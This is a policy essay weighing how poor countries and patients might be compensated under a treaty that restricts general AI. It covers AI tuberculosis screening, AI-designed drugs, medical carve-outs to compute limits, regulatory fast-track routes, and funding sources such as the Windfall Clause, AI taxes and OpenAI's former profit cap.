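The strongest evidence comes from tuberculosis, which made 10.7 million people ill in 2024 and killed 1.23 million. Doctors can cure it, but health authorities never learn of more than 3 million cases a year. Chest X-rays reveal many of these cases, including in people without symptoms, but poor districts have few radiologists to read the images. Software now scores each X-ray, and health workers send people whose scores are above a threshold for a laboratory sputum test.

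Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) screened 52,835 people for tuberculosis in and around health centres, markets and villages near Kampala, whether or not they had symptoms (*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*). At the manufacturer's threshold, the detection software identified an estimated 79% of people with the disease and correctly cleared 95% of people without it. At a lower threshold, it identified 90% but gave three times as many false alarms.

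The 83% of people with the lowest scores did not take the sputum test, so the researchers assumed for these figures that one in a thousand of them had tuberculosis. If the true rate was three in a thousand, the software caught only 66% of cases at the manufacturer's threshold.

Software can still do much better than overstretched staff. Researchers in the Chinese city of Yichang ran it on the old X-rays of 93,319 patients from county and township clinics, 273 of whom had confirmed tuberculosis. The software flagged 229 of the 273, while the radiologists who first read the images had flagged 70, according to *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*. These figures count only the cases caught, and a program that flags more people will catch more cases but also send more healthy people for tests.

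Large programmes now use the software routinely. In Delhi's slums, health workers X-rayed 168,568 people between July 2025 and March 2026. The software flagged 18,377 of them, 16,866 of those completed the follow-up test, and 877 had tuberculosis, according to The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026). That is one case found for every 192 people screened. By March 2026, more than 22 countries were using AI screening with support from the Global Fund, the main international funder of tuberculosis programmes, as Ya Libnan's *AI is helping find the people the world’s deadliest infectious disease leaves* (2026) reports. All these studies count cases found. It is still uncertain how many deaths the screening prevents, because some of those patients would have reached a doctor later anyway.

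The World Health Organization (WHO) has accepted the software since 2021. Its current guideline, WHO (2025), conditionally recommends allowing programs to replace human readers when screening people aged 15 and over. The WHO approved six products in June 2025, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). It does not yet recommend them for children, and anyone who screens positive still needs a confirmatory test before treatment.

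The evidence for AI-discovered drugs is at a much earlier stage. In 2020 researchers at MIT trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules they had tested against the bacterium *E. coli*, then used it to search a library of about 6,000 known compounds. It picked out halicin, once a candidate for treating diabetes, which cleared some drug-resistant infections in mice. A similar search in 2023 found abaucin, which suppressed a dangerous hospital bacterium in mice with infected wounds. In 2025 MIT researchers used generative AI to design new molecules, two of which worked in mice against gonorrhoea and the hospital infection MRSA. Most of the cost and failures in drug development come after testing in mice.

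### From discovery to a rural clinic

Goh and colleagues trace the history of miltefosine, a drug for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis. That history began long before modern AI, and it helps show where AI could save time.

| Stage | What happened | Could AI have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a use, early 1980s to 1995 | Two research groups discovered the compound and others developed it for cancer. In 1995 a WHO programme and the company Asta Medica took it up for leishmaniasis. | Perhaps by years, since software can search known drugs for new uses |
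| Trials, 1996 to 2002 | Doctors tested it in patients, and India approved it in 2002. | A little, in planning and analysis |
| Wider approval, 2002 to 2014 | WHO put it on its list of essential medicines within ten years. The FDA approved it in 2014. | Mainly in preparing documents |
| Supply, up to today | Health programmes face minimum orders of up to 200,000 capsules and long waits for manufacture. The drug's registration has reportedly lapsed in parts of Africa and Latin America. | Slightly, with better forecasts of demand |

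Even the period before 1995 might not have been much shorter, because somebody would still have had to pay for the trials if a computer had suggested trying the drug against leishmaniasis in 1985. Faster discovery doesn't help a patient in a country where the drug's registration has lapsed. A full course costs about $1.33 in Pakistan and $48,000 in the United States. The company that filed the American application also sold its voucher for $125 million.

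Diagnostic software skips many of these stages because it isn't a drug, but clinics still need equipment and staff to use it. Portable X-ray machines run on batteries, so unreliable electricity need not stop screening. Min, Halton and colleagues, who work for MSF, report in *Scanned* (2025) that a full set with software and an extended warranty can cost $100,000. They have seen systems sit unused because nobody trained the staff or supported them afterwards. Some countries also allow the portable machines only inside lead-lined rooms. The software is also less accurate in people with HIV or a history of tuberculosis, who are common in the places that need it most.

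The next bottleneck is the sputum test. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes how MSF's project in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila, twice raised the score at which staff referred people for testing, partly because the team's capacity was limited. After the second increase, the share of people referred fell from 33% to below 25%, and the share found to have tuberculosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. The software could have flagged more patients than the project could test. WHO's *Tuberculosis* describes new battery-powered tests that give a result in about 30 minutes. These should ease the bottleneck, but projects will still need a supply of cartridges, a worker to run the tests, and drugs for those who test positive.

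A compensation programme that paid only for software would therefore waste much of its money. Rethink Priorities recommends that funders pay for local staff and equipment alongside any AI tool, and hold the tool to the same standard of evidence as older health programmes.

### What holds poor countries back

If the programme paid for all of this and worked, patients would be healthier, but their country might not be much richer. Rethink Priorities compares three explanations of why poor countries stay poor: disease and climate, bad government, and the lack of an export industry that can employ large numbers of people. AI looks most useful against disease and climate, but many economists think the other two matter more. The programme's effects could resemble those of mobile money in East Africa, which reduced poverty and helped families through hard times, but there is much less evidence that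 it made the economy more productive.

A finance minister who had hoped general AI would bring rapid growth could therefore welcome a tuberculosis programme and still be right to say that it did not replace what the country had lost.

But the minister may have been too hopeful. Rethink Priorities also argues that more capable AI could hurt poor countries. Robots in rich countries could take over the factory work that lifted South Korea and Taiwan out of poverty, and AI could do the call-centre and coding jobs that seemed to offer another route. To the extent that general AI would have caused these losses, a halt prevents them, and poor countries need less compensation. A halt would not prevent all the harms Rethink Priorities describes, because many factory robots are narrow AI, as is the facial recognition that helps authoritarian governments watch their opponents.

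### Would it count as compensation?

Compensation has to leave people better off than they would have been under the restrictions alone. Global Health EDCTP3 announced its tuberculosis grants in September 2026, and AI screening had spread to more than 22 countries by then, although no country had banned general AI. If a government signed a treaty next year and listed these programmes as its contribution, it would be offering poor countries what they would have received anyway.

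New money for AI can also replace other health aid. A donor that gave $500 million for AI diagnostics and cut its other health aid by $300 million would have added only $200 million. Recipients can guard against such cuts by asking donors to promise a total for all health aid, measured against what they spent before the treaty. But recipients cannot observe what a donor would have spent without the treaty. A donor that already planned to raise its budget could present the increase as compensation, and one that had planned deep cuts could be making a real sacrifice by keeping its budget level.

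There is also a moral version of the problem. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. One of its arguments, based on human rights, is that those who control a technology can have a duty to provide it when it is the best practical way to meet a basic need such as health. If that is right, rich countries already owe a poor village the means to detect tuberculosis, with or without a treaty, so providing them would not compensate the village for what it loses under the treaty.

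This objection has less force when the money is a side payment. A government deciding whether to sign will compare the offer with what it would get by refusing. If it doubts that the rich countries would otherwise pay what they owe, a binding promise to pay is worth something to it, whether or not the payment counts as compensation.

The main difficulty for individual patients is that the programme helps different people from those who lose most. The slum residents whose tuberculosis the software finds may well live decades longer. A patient with motor neurone disease, in Delhi or Toronto, gets nothing from the screening and still loses the chance of a cure. To offer that patient anything, governments would have to speed up narrow research on motor neurone disease and get the results to patients sooner.

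## Could narrow medical systems reach patients faster?

Under the restrictions, a new medical AI system might need two permissions. The body running the treaty would have to let the developer train it, if the training used enough computation, and a medical regulator would have to let doctors use it. When AI helps find a drug, the regulator mainly assesses the drug rather than the software.

### Permission to train

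Many medical systems are small enough that MIRI's draft treaty would not restrict them. AlphaFold 2 took roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, below the 10²² at which the draft's controls begin. Some newer biology models are much larger. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took just over 10²⁴ operations, and Evo 2, a DNA model from 2025, took about twice as many. MIRI's ceiling would forbid both unless the treaty included a written exception. Aguirre's much higher cap would allow them.

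*Article IV* of an earlier version of MIRI's treaty, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets the treaty's agency authorise carve-outs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and some other uses. Two thirds of the agency's Executive Council must agree, and its Director-General must deem the activity safe. A carve-out can permit a training run above 10²⁴ operations under the agency's supervision. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, it can create a presumption that the agency will approve them.

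*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives the council 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries from around the world. No member has a veto, and a medical carve-out needs two thirds of the votes, so if everyone votes, ten countries can pass one and six can block it. But the draft contradicts itself, because its rules for the council leave carve-outs off the list of decisions that need two thirds and require a simple majority for everything else, which would be eight votes. In the later version by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with only the United States and China, so any two-thirds vote would need both.

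Neither the council nor the Director-General has to follow any standard of evidence. Article IV contains no test of whether a carve-out is safe or whether a system is really medical. The Director-General's judgement is not very independent either, because the council appoints and can dismiss the Director-General.

The draft is more specific about ordinary training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The agency sees the code and data beforehand, can examine copies of the model during training, and can order a pause if it finds worrying abilities. A real treaty could require at least as much for medical carve-outs.

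### How a medical exception could go wrong

Suppose the council exempts any system "for medical use", and a company applies to train an assistant for doctors with 10²⁶ operations. The assistant has to read case notes, follow new research and explain treatments to patients. The company therefore trains it on much of the internet, thousands of textbooks and a large amount of computer code, which produces a general model labelled as a medical one. Google built its medical model Med-PaLM in 2022 by lightly adapting PaLM, a general language model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. A company whose stated aim was to cure ageing could use the exemption to justify building an automated scientist, which is close to what the treaty is supposed to prevent.

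A company can truthfully call a model medical even if it can do much else, because a medical purpose doesn't limit what a model can do. Training data is a better guide to a model's abilities, and inspectors can check it before training starts. A model trained only on protein sequences or X-rays will not learn to write software. A sensible rule would probably quickly approve models trained only on molecules, scans or laboratory measurements, and treat any model trained on large amounts of general text as a general model. Biology models would still need a separate check, since even a narrow one might help someone design a dangerous virus.

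A strict exception has drawbacks too. Under Article IV, an ordinary run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, but the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes. Governments can only appeal against excessive delay. Foreign inspectors would also need access to training data, which for a hospital means patient records, and privacy laws might forbid that.

*Article VIII* of the treaty limits research into better training methods. An exemption from the training limit does not lift these research limits, so they could slow medicine too. AlphaFold 2 owed much of its success to a new kind of neural network, related to the transformers behind chatbots. A team attempting something similar might first have to ask the agency whether the work was banned or only subject to monitoring.

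The restrictions would not matter for most X-ray software, because the models are so small. They would mainly delay developers of large biology models, whose products are years from reaching any patient. A six-month wait would matter much more to a company that wanted to release a large diagnostic model and update it every few months.

### The regulators' fast routes

Medical regulators already have several ways to get systems to patients faster, so a government could count only further time savings as compensation. The main American, British and European routes shorten different parts of the process.

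| Route | What qualifies | What it shortens |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough designation (US) | Drugs and devices for serious illness that promise a large improvement | Development, through close advice from the FDA |
| Accelerated approval (US) | Drugs that improve an early sign of benefit, such as tumour size | Trials before sale; the company must confirm the benefit later |
| National priority voucher (US) | Drugs that serve one of five national priorities | Review, from 10–12 months to 1–2 |
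| Predetermined change control plan (US) | Medical software and other devices whose makers plan updates | Repeated reviews of those updates |
| Innovative Licensing and Access Pathway (UK) | Promising new medicines | The gap between trials and use in the National Health Service |
| International Recognition Procedure (UK) | Drugs that a trusted foreign regulator has approved | Review, to 60 or 110 days |
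| PRIME and accelerated assessment (EU) | Drugs for unmet medical needs | Development, through early advice; review, from 210 days to 150, not counting pauses |
| Conditional authorisation (EU) | Drugs for serious illness with incomplete evidence | Trials before sale |

The national priority voucher was the boldest attempt to shorten the review itself. Unlike with the neglected-disease voucher, the holder cannot sell it or use it for another drug. According to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), the FDA announced the scheme in June 2025 and gave vouchers to 22 drugs. Twelve have since won approval, several at least eight months early. They include the first gene therapy for inherited deafness, but also a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy.

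Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one- to two-month timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. Other critics suspected that the scheme favoured companies that had agreed to President Trump's demands on prices. The FDA has awarded no new vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026. In November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the scheme, though the health department insists that it continues. If a government offered faster review as compensation, it would do better to put it into law, because a commissioner's pilot scheme can stall when the commissioner leaves.

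Change control plans suit narrow AI particularly well. Developers often want to retrain their software, and each significant change would normally need a new application. Since December 2022, American law has let a company submit, along with the original device, a plan describing the intended changes, their risks and the tests each new version must pass. For example, the maker of an X-ray program might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release each version only if it still caught 90% of cases on a fixed set of images. Adding a second disease would fall outside that plan and need a new application. Such a plan is much harder to write for a general assistant, because nobody can list everything doctors might ask it to do.

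Britain has a scheme called the AI Airlock, in which developers test AI devices under the regulator's supervision. It helps both sides work out what evidence they need, but does not itself lead to approval.

### Where the years go

A new drug takes about 16 years from the start of research to approval. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* estimates that discovery and preclinical testing, mostly in cells and animals, take 5.5 years. The later stages averaged 10.5 years for the period 2011–2020, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* (Nuijten and van Gelder, 2026). Phase I trials mainly test safety in a few people, phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase III trials test it in larger groups.

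| Stage | Average length (years) | Years saved by halving it | Share of the whole |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Discovery | 4.5 | 2.25 | 14% |
| Preclinical testing | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3% |
| Phase I | 2.3 | 1.15 | 7% |
| Phase II | 3.6 | 1.8 | 11% |
| Phase III | 3.3 | 1.65 | 10% |
| Review | 1.3 | 0.65 | 4% |
| **Total** | **16.0** | **8.0** | **50%** |

Halving the review saves about eight months, and halving discovery saves two and a quarter years. With both changes, the process would still take about 13 years. The two sources describe different groups of drugs, so the total is approximate. Older figures, with shorter trials and a total of 13.5 years, show the same pattern. Halving the review saves 6% of the total, and halving discovery saves 17%.

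Changing what happens before the review saves more time. Nuijten and van Gelder report that drugs with accelerated approval finish development about three years sooner, and those with breakthrough designation about 1.3 years sooner. These drugs may have been unusually promising to begin with, so the routes may account for only part of the time saved.

Reducing the number of drugs that fail in trials could help patients more than speeding up the ones that succeed. The share of drugs entering phase I that eventually win approval has fallen to 6.7%, according to Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024). The success rate is lowest in phase II, at 28%. If narrow AI could choose drugs well enough to double that rate, and the other rates stayed the same, the same number of drugs entering trials would yield twice as many treatments. However, AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy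 for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that AI-discovered drugs have so far generally failed in phase II about as often as others.

The timeline also affects how much patients lose from the restrictions, because a cure discovered by general AI would need trials too. If a general model found a promising molecule for motor neurone disease tomorrow, the remaining stages would take 11.5 years on average. A patient with three years left would probably not live to see it approved. Very capable AI might shorten trials, or predict their results so well that regulators would accept less testing. But regulators would want to see many correct predictions first, which would take years.

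For the same reason, faster narrow research would come too late for this patient unless the drug was already in trials. A drug about to enter phase III is 4.6 years from approval, or nearly four if the regulator halved its review time. If the regulator accepted the phase II results, the wait would fall to about 1.3 years. A faster regulator could therefore help people close to death mainly by approving drugs on weaker evidence. Some patients can also get an unapproved drug through expanded access, if the company agrees to supply it.

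### The price of approving early

Cancer drugs provide the best evidence on what happens after accelerated approval. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approved uses for more than five years. Later trials showed that patients lived longer or better in 43% of cases. The FDA nevertheless converted 63% to regular approval, sometimes because the drug had again improved only an early sign such as tumour size. Companies withdrew 22%, and the rest were unresolved. Many patients took drugs with no proven benefit, though those drugs may still work.

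Patients with motor neurone disease have had a similar experience. In 2022 Canada and the United States approved Relyvrio, known in Canada as Albrioza, largely on a 24-week trial in 137 people. The US gave it regular approval even though the evidence was thin. In 2024 a trial in 664 people found no benefit, and the manufacturer, Amylyx, took the drug off the market in both countries.

A patient with three years left might reasonably take a drug before it is proven to work, since waiting for proof could mean never getting it. Someone with twenty years left and a decent existing treatment has much more to gain by waiting. Early approval can also delay proof for later patients, because once a drug is on sale, people have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require companies to start the confirming trial before they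 receive accelerated approval. A compensation programme that relied on early approval would need that rule and regulators willing to withdraw drugs that failed.

AI devices already face less demanding regulation than drugs. Most reach the American market after the maker shows they are similar to a device already on sale, often without a new trial in patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

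A recall can be as minor as a software correction, and the recall count excludes errors that nobody reported. Still, the early recalls suggest that some products needed more testing before sale. Patients would probably gain more from better trials of diagnostic AI than from even faster approval.

### Drugs designed with AI

Rentosertib is among the most advanced drugs from generative AI. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Going from target to preclinical candidate took roughly 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts the usual time at three to five years, so AI may have saved 1.5 to 3.5 years.

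*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week trial of the drug in 71 patients. The researchers measured how much air patients could forcefully breathe out, which normally declines as the disease advances. This volume rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among the 17 on placebo.

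The difference of about 119 millilitres would matter to patients if it is real. But the groups were small, and a rough calculation from the published margins of error gives an uncertainty of about 130 millilitres either way, so chance could explain the result. The trial's main purpose was to test safety. Seven of the 18 patients on that dose had a serious adverse event from any cause, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. Xu and colleagues judged that the treatment caused few of the serious events, though liver problems and diarrhoea made some patients stop taking it.

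A phase III trial should give a much clearer answer. McTiernan (2026) reports in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* that it will follow 320 patients at 47 centres in China for a year. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September, so full results cannot arrive before late 2027, and recruitment will probably delay them further.

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is closer to market. The American company Nimbus found it with Schrödinger software that combines machine learning with simulations of how molecules bind, so whether AI "designed" it depends on the definition. Takeda, which now owns the drug, tested it in phase III trials with nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). Zasocitinib also beat an approved rival, Sotyktu, in a direct comparison, according to Gardner's *Takeda's $4B TYK2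 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026). The FDA should decide on approval by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

Zasocitinib suggests that computer-aided design can produce a drug that works in large trials. But it treats psoriasis, which already has several good treatments and a lucrative market, and it doesn't help people with untreatable diseases.

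### Which patients would benefit

Faster approval helps patients first in countries whose regulators offer it and whose health systems can pay. Some people with rare diseases may benefit particularly. In October 2026 the FDA announced a new plan for reviewing rare-disease drugs, which one analyst thought would leave investors with less of a "guessing game", according to *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026). If the plan attracts investment in treatments for motor neurone disease, a future patient in Toronto may also benefit, because companies often apply in Canada soon afterwards. A patient in Malawi could wait many years for the company to apply there.

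Poorer countries can shorten that wait by relying on another regulator's work. The WHO's prequalification programme checks the quality, safety and effectiveness of products for selected health needs. A national regulator can then use the WHO's reports and aim to decide within 90 days. The European Medicines Agency also assesses some drugs meant for use outside Europe. In November 2018 it gave a favourable opinion on fexinidazole, the sleeping-sickness treatment, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo approved the drug the following month.

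Relying on foreign approvals also means relying on foreign evidence. A country that copied an accelerated approval would need to hear quickly if the later trial failed, and be able to remove the drug from its clinics. Software also needs local testing, because a program that works in Boston may do worse on patients with different diseases or on images from older machines. Rich countries are cautious about foreign evidence too. In 2022 the FDA decided that a trial carried out only in China was not enough to approve sintilimab, a lung-cancer drug, and rentosertib could face the same objection.

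A treaty could require any company that used a new fast route to apply for WHO prequalification, where the programme covers the product, or for approval in a group of poorer countries within a year. That would cost little, since the company would already have most of the documents. But approval only allows a health ministry to buy the drug, and the ministry would still have to find the money.

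## Where would the money come from?

Most existing plans for sharing the wealth from AI would draw on the profits of very capable general systems. A narrow-only regime would stop companies from building those systems, so most of the profits would never exist, and compensation would lose its most obvious source of funding.

How much money would be left depends on the rules. Companies would keep earning something from existing general models under Aguirre's scheme or the MIRI draft, but not under a rule that literally allowed only narrow AI.

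### The Windfall Clause

The best-known plan is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) set out in a report of that name from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. A company that signs makes a binding promise to donate part of its profits if AI ever makes them extraordinarily large. The report defines a windfall as annual pre-tax profits of at least about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Companies have to sign while a windfall still looks unlikely, because a company that already expects one would lose too much by signing.

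The report's illustrative rates work like income tax bands.

| Part of the company's annual profits, as a share of world output | Share of that part it donates |
|---|---:|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Each rate applies only to the profits inside its band, so a company always keeps at least half of any extra profit. The 1% rate is about what a typical large American company already gives to charity. This low rate gets a company used to paying before the sums become large, and makes it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

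World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year. Suppose that without any restrictions a general AI company earns 2% of that, or $2.4 trillion. It would donate:

- nothing on the first $120 billion
- 1% of the next $1,080 billion, which is $10.8 billion
- 20% of the remaining $1,200 billion, which is $240 billion.

The total is $250.8 billion, about a tenth of the company's profits. Under a narrow-only regime, a company that sells only X-ray software and protein models would owe nothing even if it earned $10 billion a year, which would be a great success for such a company. A company that kept selling today's general models might earn $200 billion and would owe 1% of $80 billion, or $800 million.

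| Company | Annual profit | Share of world output | Donation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General AI, no restrictions | $2,400 billion | 2% | $250.8 billion |
| Existing general models only | $200 billion | 0.17% | $0.8 billion |
| Narrow tools only | $10 billion | 0.008% | $0 |

The bands apply to each company separately, which reduces the total further. Twelve narrow-AI companies earning $100 billion each would together earn the equivalent of 1% of world output and owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues expected profits to concentrate partly because a general system can use what it learns in one field to do work in another. They noted that if AI worked better within single fields, many separate industries might each have their own monopoly. A law allowing only narrow AI would produce a similar result.

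Lower thresholds would not help much. If every threshold were a hundred times lower, the company with $10 billion in profits would owe $88 million. Governments could also demand higher rates, but few companies would volunteer to pay them.

The clause could still pay out after a temporary halt. Governments could make signing it a condition of every AI company's licence, and the companies would owe a share of any windfall they made once the halt ended. But at 5% interest, even a guaranteed payment of $250.8 billion thirty years from now is worth about $58 billion today, and many of the patients who lost most would be dead by then.

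### Why directors may sign it

Directors must act in their company's interests, so shareholders might sue them for promising to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues mainly consider the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Its courts seldom second-guess business decisions, and they accept that charitable gifts can benefit a company by earning goodwill. The gifts must be "reasonable", and the courts use the limit on tax-deductible corporate giving, which is 10% of taxable income, as a guide. The $250.8 billion donation in the example would slightly exceed that limit.

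The report answers that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors make it. For a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards, that expected cost is about $650 million after discounting at 10% a year. This is some 60% more than the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year.

The report compares this with share options. In 2005, investors valued Facebook at $100 million. Later that year, the company gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually gained him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The options were worth far less when the directors granted them, so they were not absurd pay for the head of such a small company.

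A company that signs might get better relations with its staff, its customers and governments that could otherwise tax or seize its profits. Chinese company law goes further than Delaware's by requiring companies to "bear social responsibilities", though the report stresses that this is not an expert reading of Chinese law.

The legal argument depends on a windfall being unlikely, and AI companies' prospects have improved enormously since 2020. A credible ban on more capable general AI would make a windfall unlikely again. Directors could then sign the promise in good conscience because it would cost their shareholders almost nothing, but it would also have almost no value to anyone else.

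### Objections to the clause

Companies might try to avoid paying. To stop a signatory from moving profits to a subsidiary, O'Keefe and colleagues would bind its whole corporate group. They would also count the price of any AI it sold as profit. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, was not reassured by this. In a 2020 critique, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he calculated that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for one year.

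Investors might also prefer companies that had not signed, which would put more public-spirited companies at a disadvantage. The report suggests that signatories could donate shares instead of cash and sell new investors a class of shares with a prior claim on the windfall. It admits that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates bad incentives.

The Collective Intelligence Project's main criticism of the clause, in *Predistribution over Redistribution*, is that it takes effect only after AI has made wealth extremely concentrated, which the Project would rather prevent. A narrow-only regime might prevent some of that concentration, but it would leave the clause with nothing to distribute.

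Others ask why governments should not tax the windfall instead. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in an earlier paper also called *The Windfall Clause*, accept that taxation might be better overall. They defend the clause because it needs consent from individual companies rather than a political majority, and because it could pay people in any country, whereas taxes mostly benefit the country that collects them.

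### Sources that depend less on a windfall

Other sources of money would hold up better under the restrictions, though those tied to AI companies would still shrink.

| Source | Who pays | Does it survive the restrictions? | Can the money legally go abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI profits | Owners of AI companies | Partly | Yes, if legislators vote to send it |
| Tax on computing | Chip owners and their customers | Mostly | Yes, if legislators vote to send it |
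| Public shareholdings | AI companies or taxpayers, depending on how the state gets the shares | Partly, at lower share prices | Yes, if the fund's law allows it |
| Company-linked foundations | The foundation, out of its shares | Partly, at lower share prices | Yes, for charitable purposes |
| Licence and carve-out fees | Developers | Yes, since the restrictions create them | Yes, most easily if a treaty body collects them |
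| Ordinary taxes | Taxpayers in richer countries | Yes | Yes, as foreign aid |

A special tax on AI profits suits a world of narrow AI better than the Windfall Clause does, because it needs no threshold. The narrow-AI company that owed nothing under the clause would pay $2 billion under a 20% tax. *Democratising AI* (2023) reports a concern that taxes might not be enough if a few laboratories made monopoly windfalls. That is much less of a worry under the restrictions, but governments would also have far less profit to tax.

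A tax on computing would be harder to avoid than a tax on profits, because companies can move profits to low-tax countries more easily than they can hide a building full of chips. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would already be tracking most large collections of chips, which is the main thing a computing tax needs. For example, charging 10 cents an hour for each of ten million chips running all year would raise about $8.8 billion. Users of general assistants, who already lose from the restrictions, would pay some of that. The tax would also make narrow medical research more expensive. Governments could exempt that research, but companies would then try to pass off other work as medical.

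Both taxes would raise most of their money where the companies and data centres are, mainly in the United States and China. Malawi could collect very little of this money itself and would depend on votes in foreign legislatures.

### Public shareholdings and dividends

Aguirre wants the public to own part of the AI industry. In *Keep the Future Human*, he suggests that governments could tax AI companies and put some of the receipts into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that would buy shares in the same companies and pay dividends to the population. Unlike most plans for sharing AI wealth, Aguirre's is designed for a world with his restrictions in place.

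American politicians have taken up a similar idea without the restrictions. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that AI companies pay the US government a 50% levy in shares (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Sanders argues that the American public should share in the proceeds because AI companies built their systems on the work of creators in the US and around the world. President Trump ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund in 2025, and in June 2026 he said he would meet AI executives about "giving back something to the public". His administration has already taken stakes in Intel, US Steel and several other companies.

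A fund that owned half of an AI company worth $1 trillion would hold about $1,470 for each American. If it paid out 4% of its value a year, each person would receive about $59 annually. The fund might have to sell shares to pay even that, because according to Zuckerman both OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have struggled to make a profit.

Economists on the left and right object that the US government runs a deficit, so it would have to borrow to invest. This is a good objection to buying shares with public money, but it applies less to Sanders's levy, under which the government would receive the shares without paying for them.

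For compensation, timing matters more. If the government takes its shares before a ban, the public bears part of the fall in their price. If it buys them afterwards, it pays less, but the shares will probably earn less too. A government that sold its shares just before announcing a ban would get the full price for them, but it would be cheating the buyers.

A public shareholding could also make a ban less likely. A government with $500 billion in AI shares would lose money if it restricted the companies, and so would every voter who received a dividend. Zuckerman warns that a fund might end up protecting AI companies from regulation and competition. Norway's oil fund, worth more than $2 trillion, avoids relying on one industry by investing in thousands of companies worldwide. An AI fund that did the same would have less to lose from a ban.

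Most recent proposals for an AI dividend are meant for a country's own people. Trump and Sanders both have Americans in mind, and Aguirre's fund would pay "the populace" of whichever country set it up. A legislature could give foreigners a share, but its own voters would then receive less.

More than a thousand people, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, have signed the AI Pledge for Humanity, which mentions an income for everyone. They promise to "invest meaningfully" from their AI-related earnings in creating such a dividend. The pledge doesn't specify how much they must give or how the money would reach people in other countries.

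### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. It began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in March 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise billions of dollars for computing. OpenAI (2019) announced that the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and that any returns above investors' limits would go to the non-profit. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected later ones to accept lower multiples.

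In 2023 The Economist reported that OpenAI's profit cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change the company had not acknowledged, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach about 620 times after ten years. In May 2025 OpenAI announced plans to remove the cap entirely (Fortune, 2025). The change took effect on 28 October 2025, after Delaware's attorney general declared that she had no objection and California's attorney general said he would not oppose it in court, according to a later Fortune report (2025).

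Everyone who owns part of OpenAI now holds ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the division at the time of the change:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26%, worth about $130 billion, and kept control of the company.
- Microsoft held about 27%.
- Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

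The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's restructuring a theft of at least $250 billion from the public in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. OpenAI justifies the new structure by saying it makes raising capital easier. Mowshowitz accepts that future investors might insist on uncapped shares, but sees no reason to have lifted the cap on returns for existing investors.

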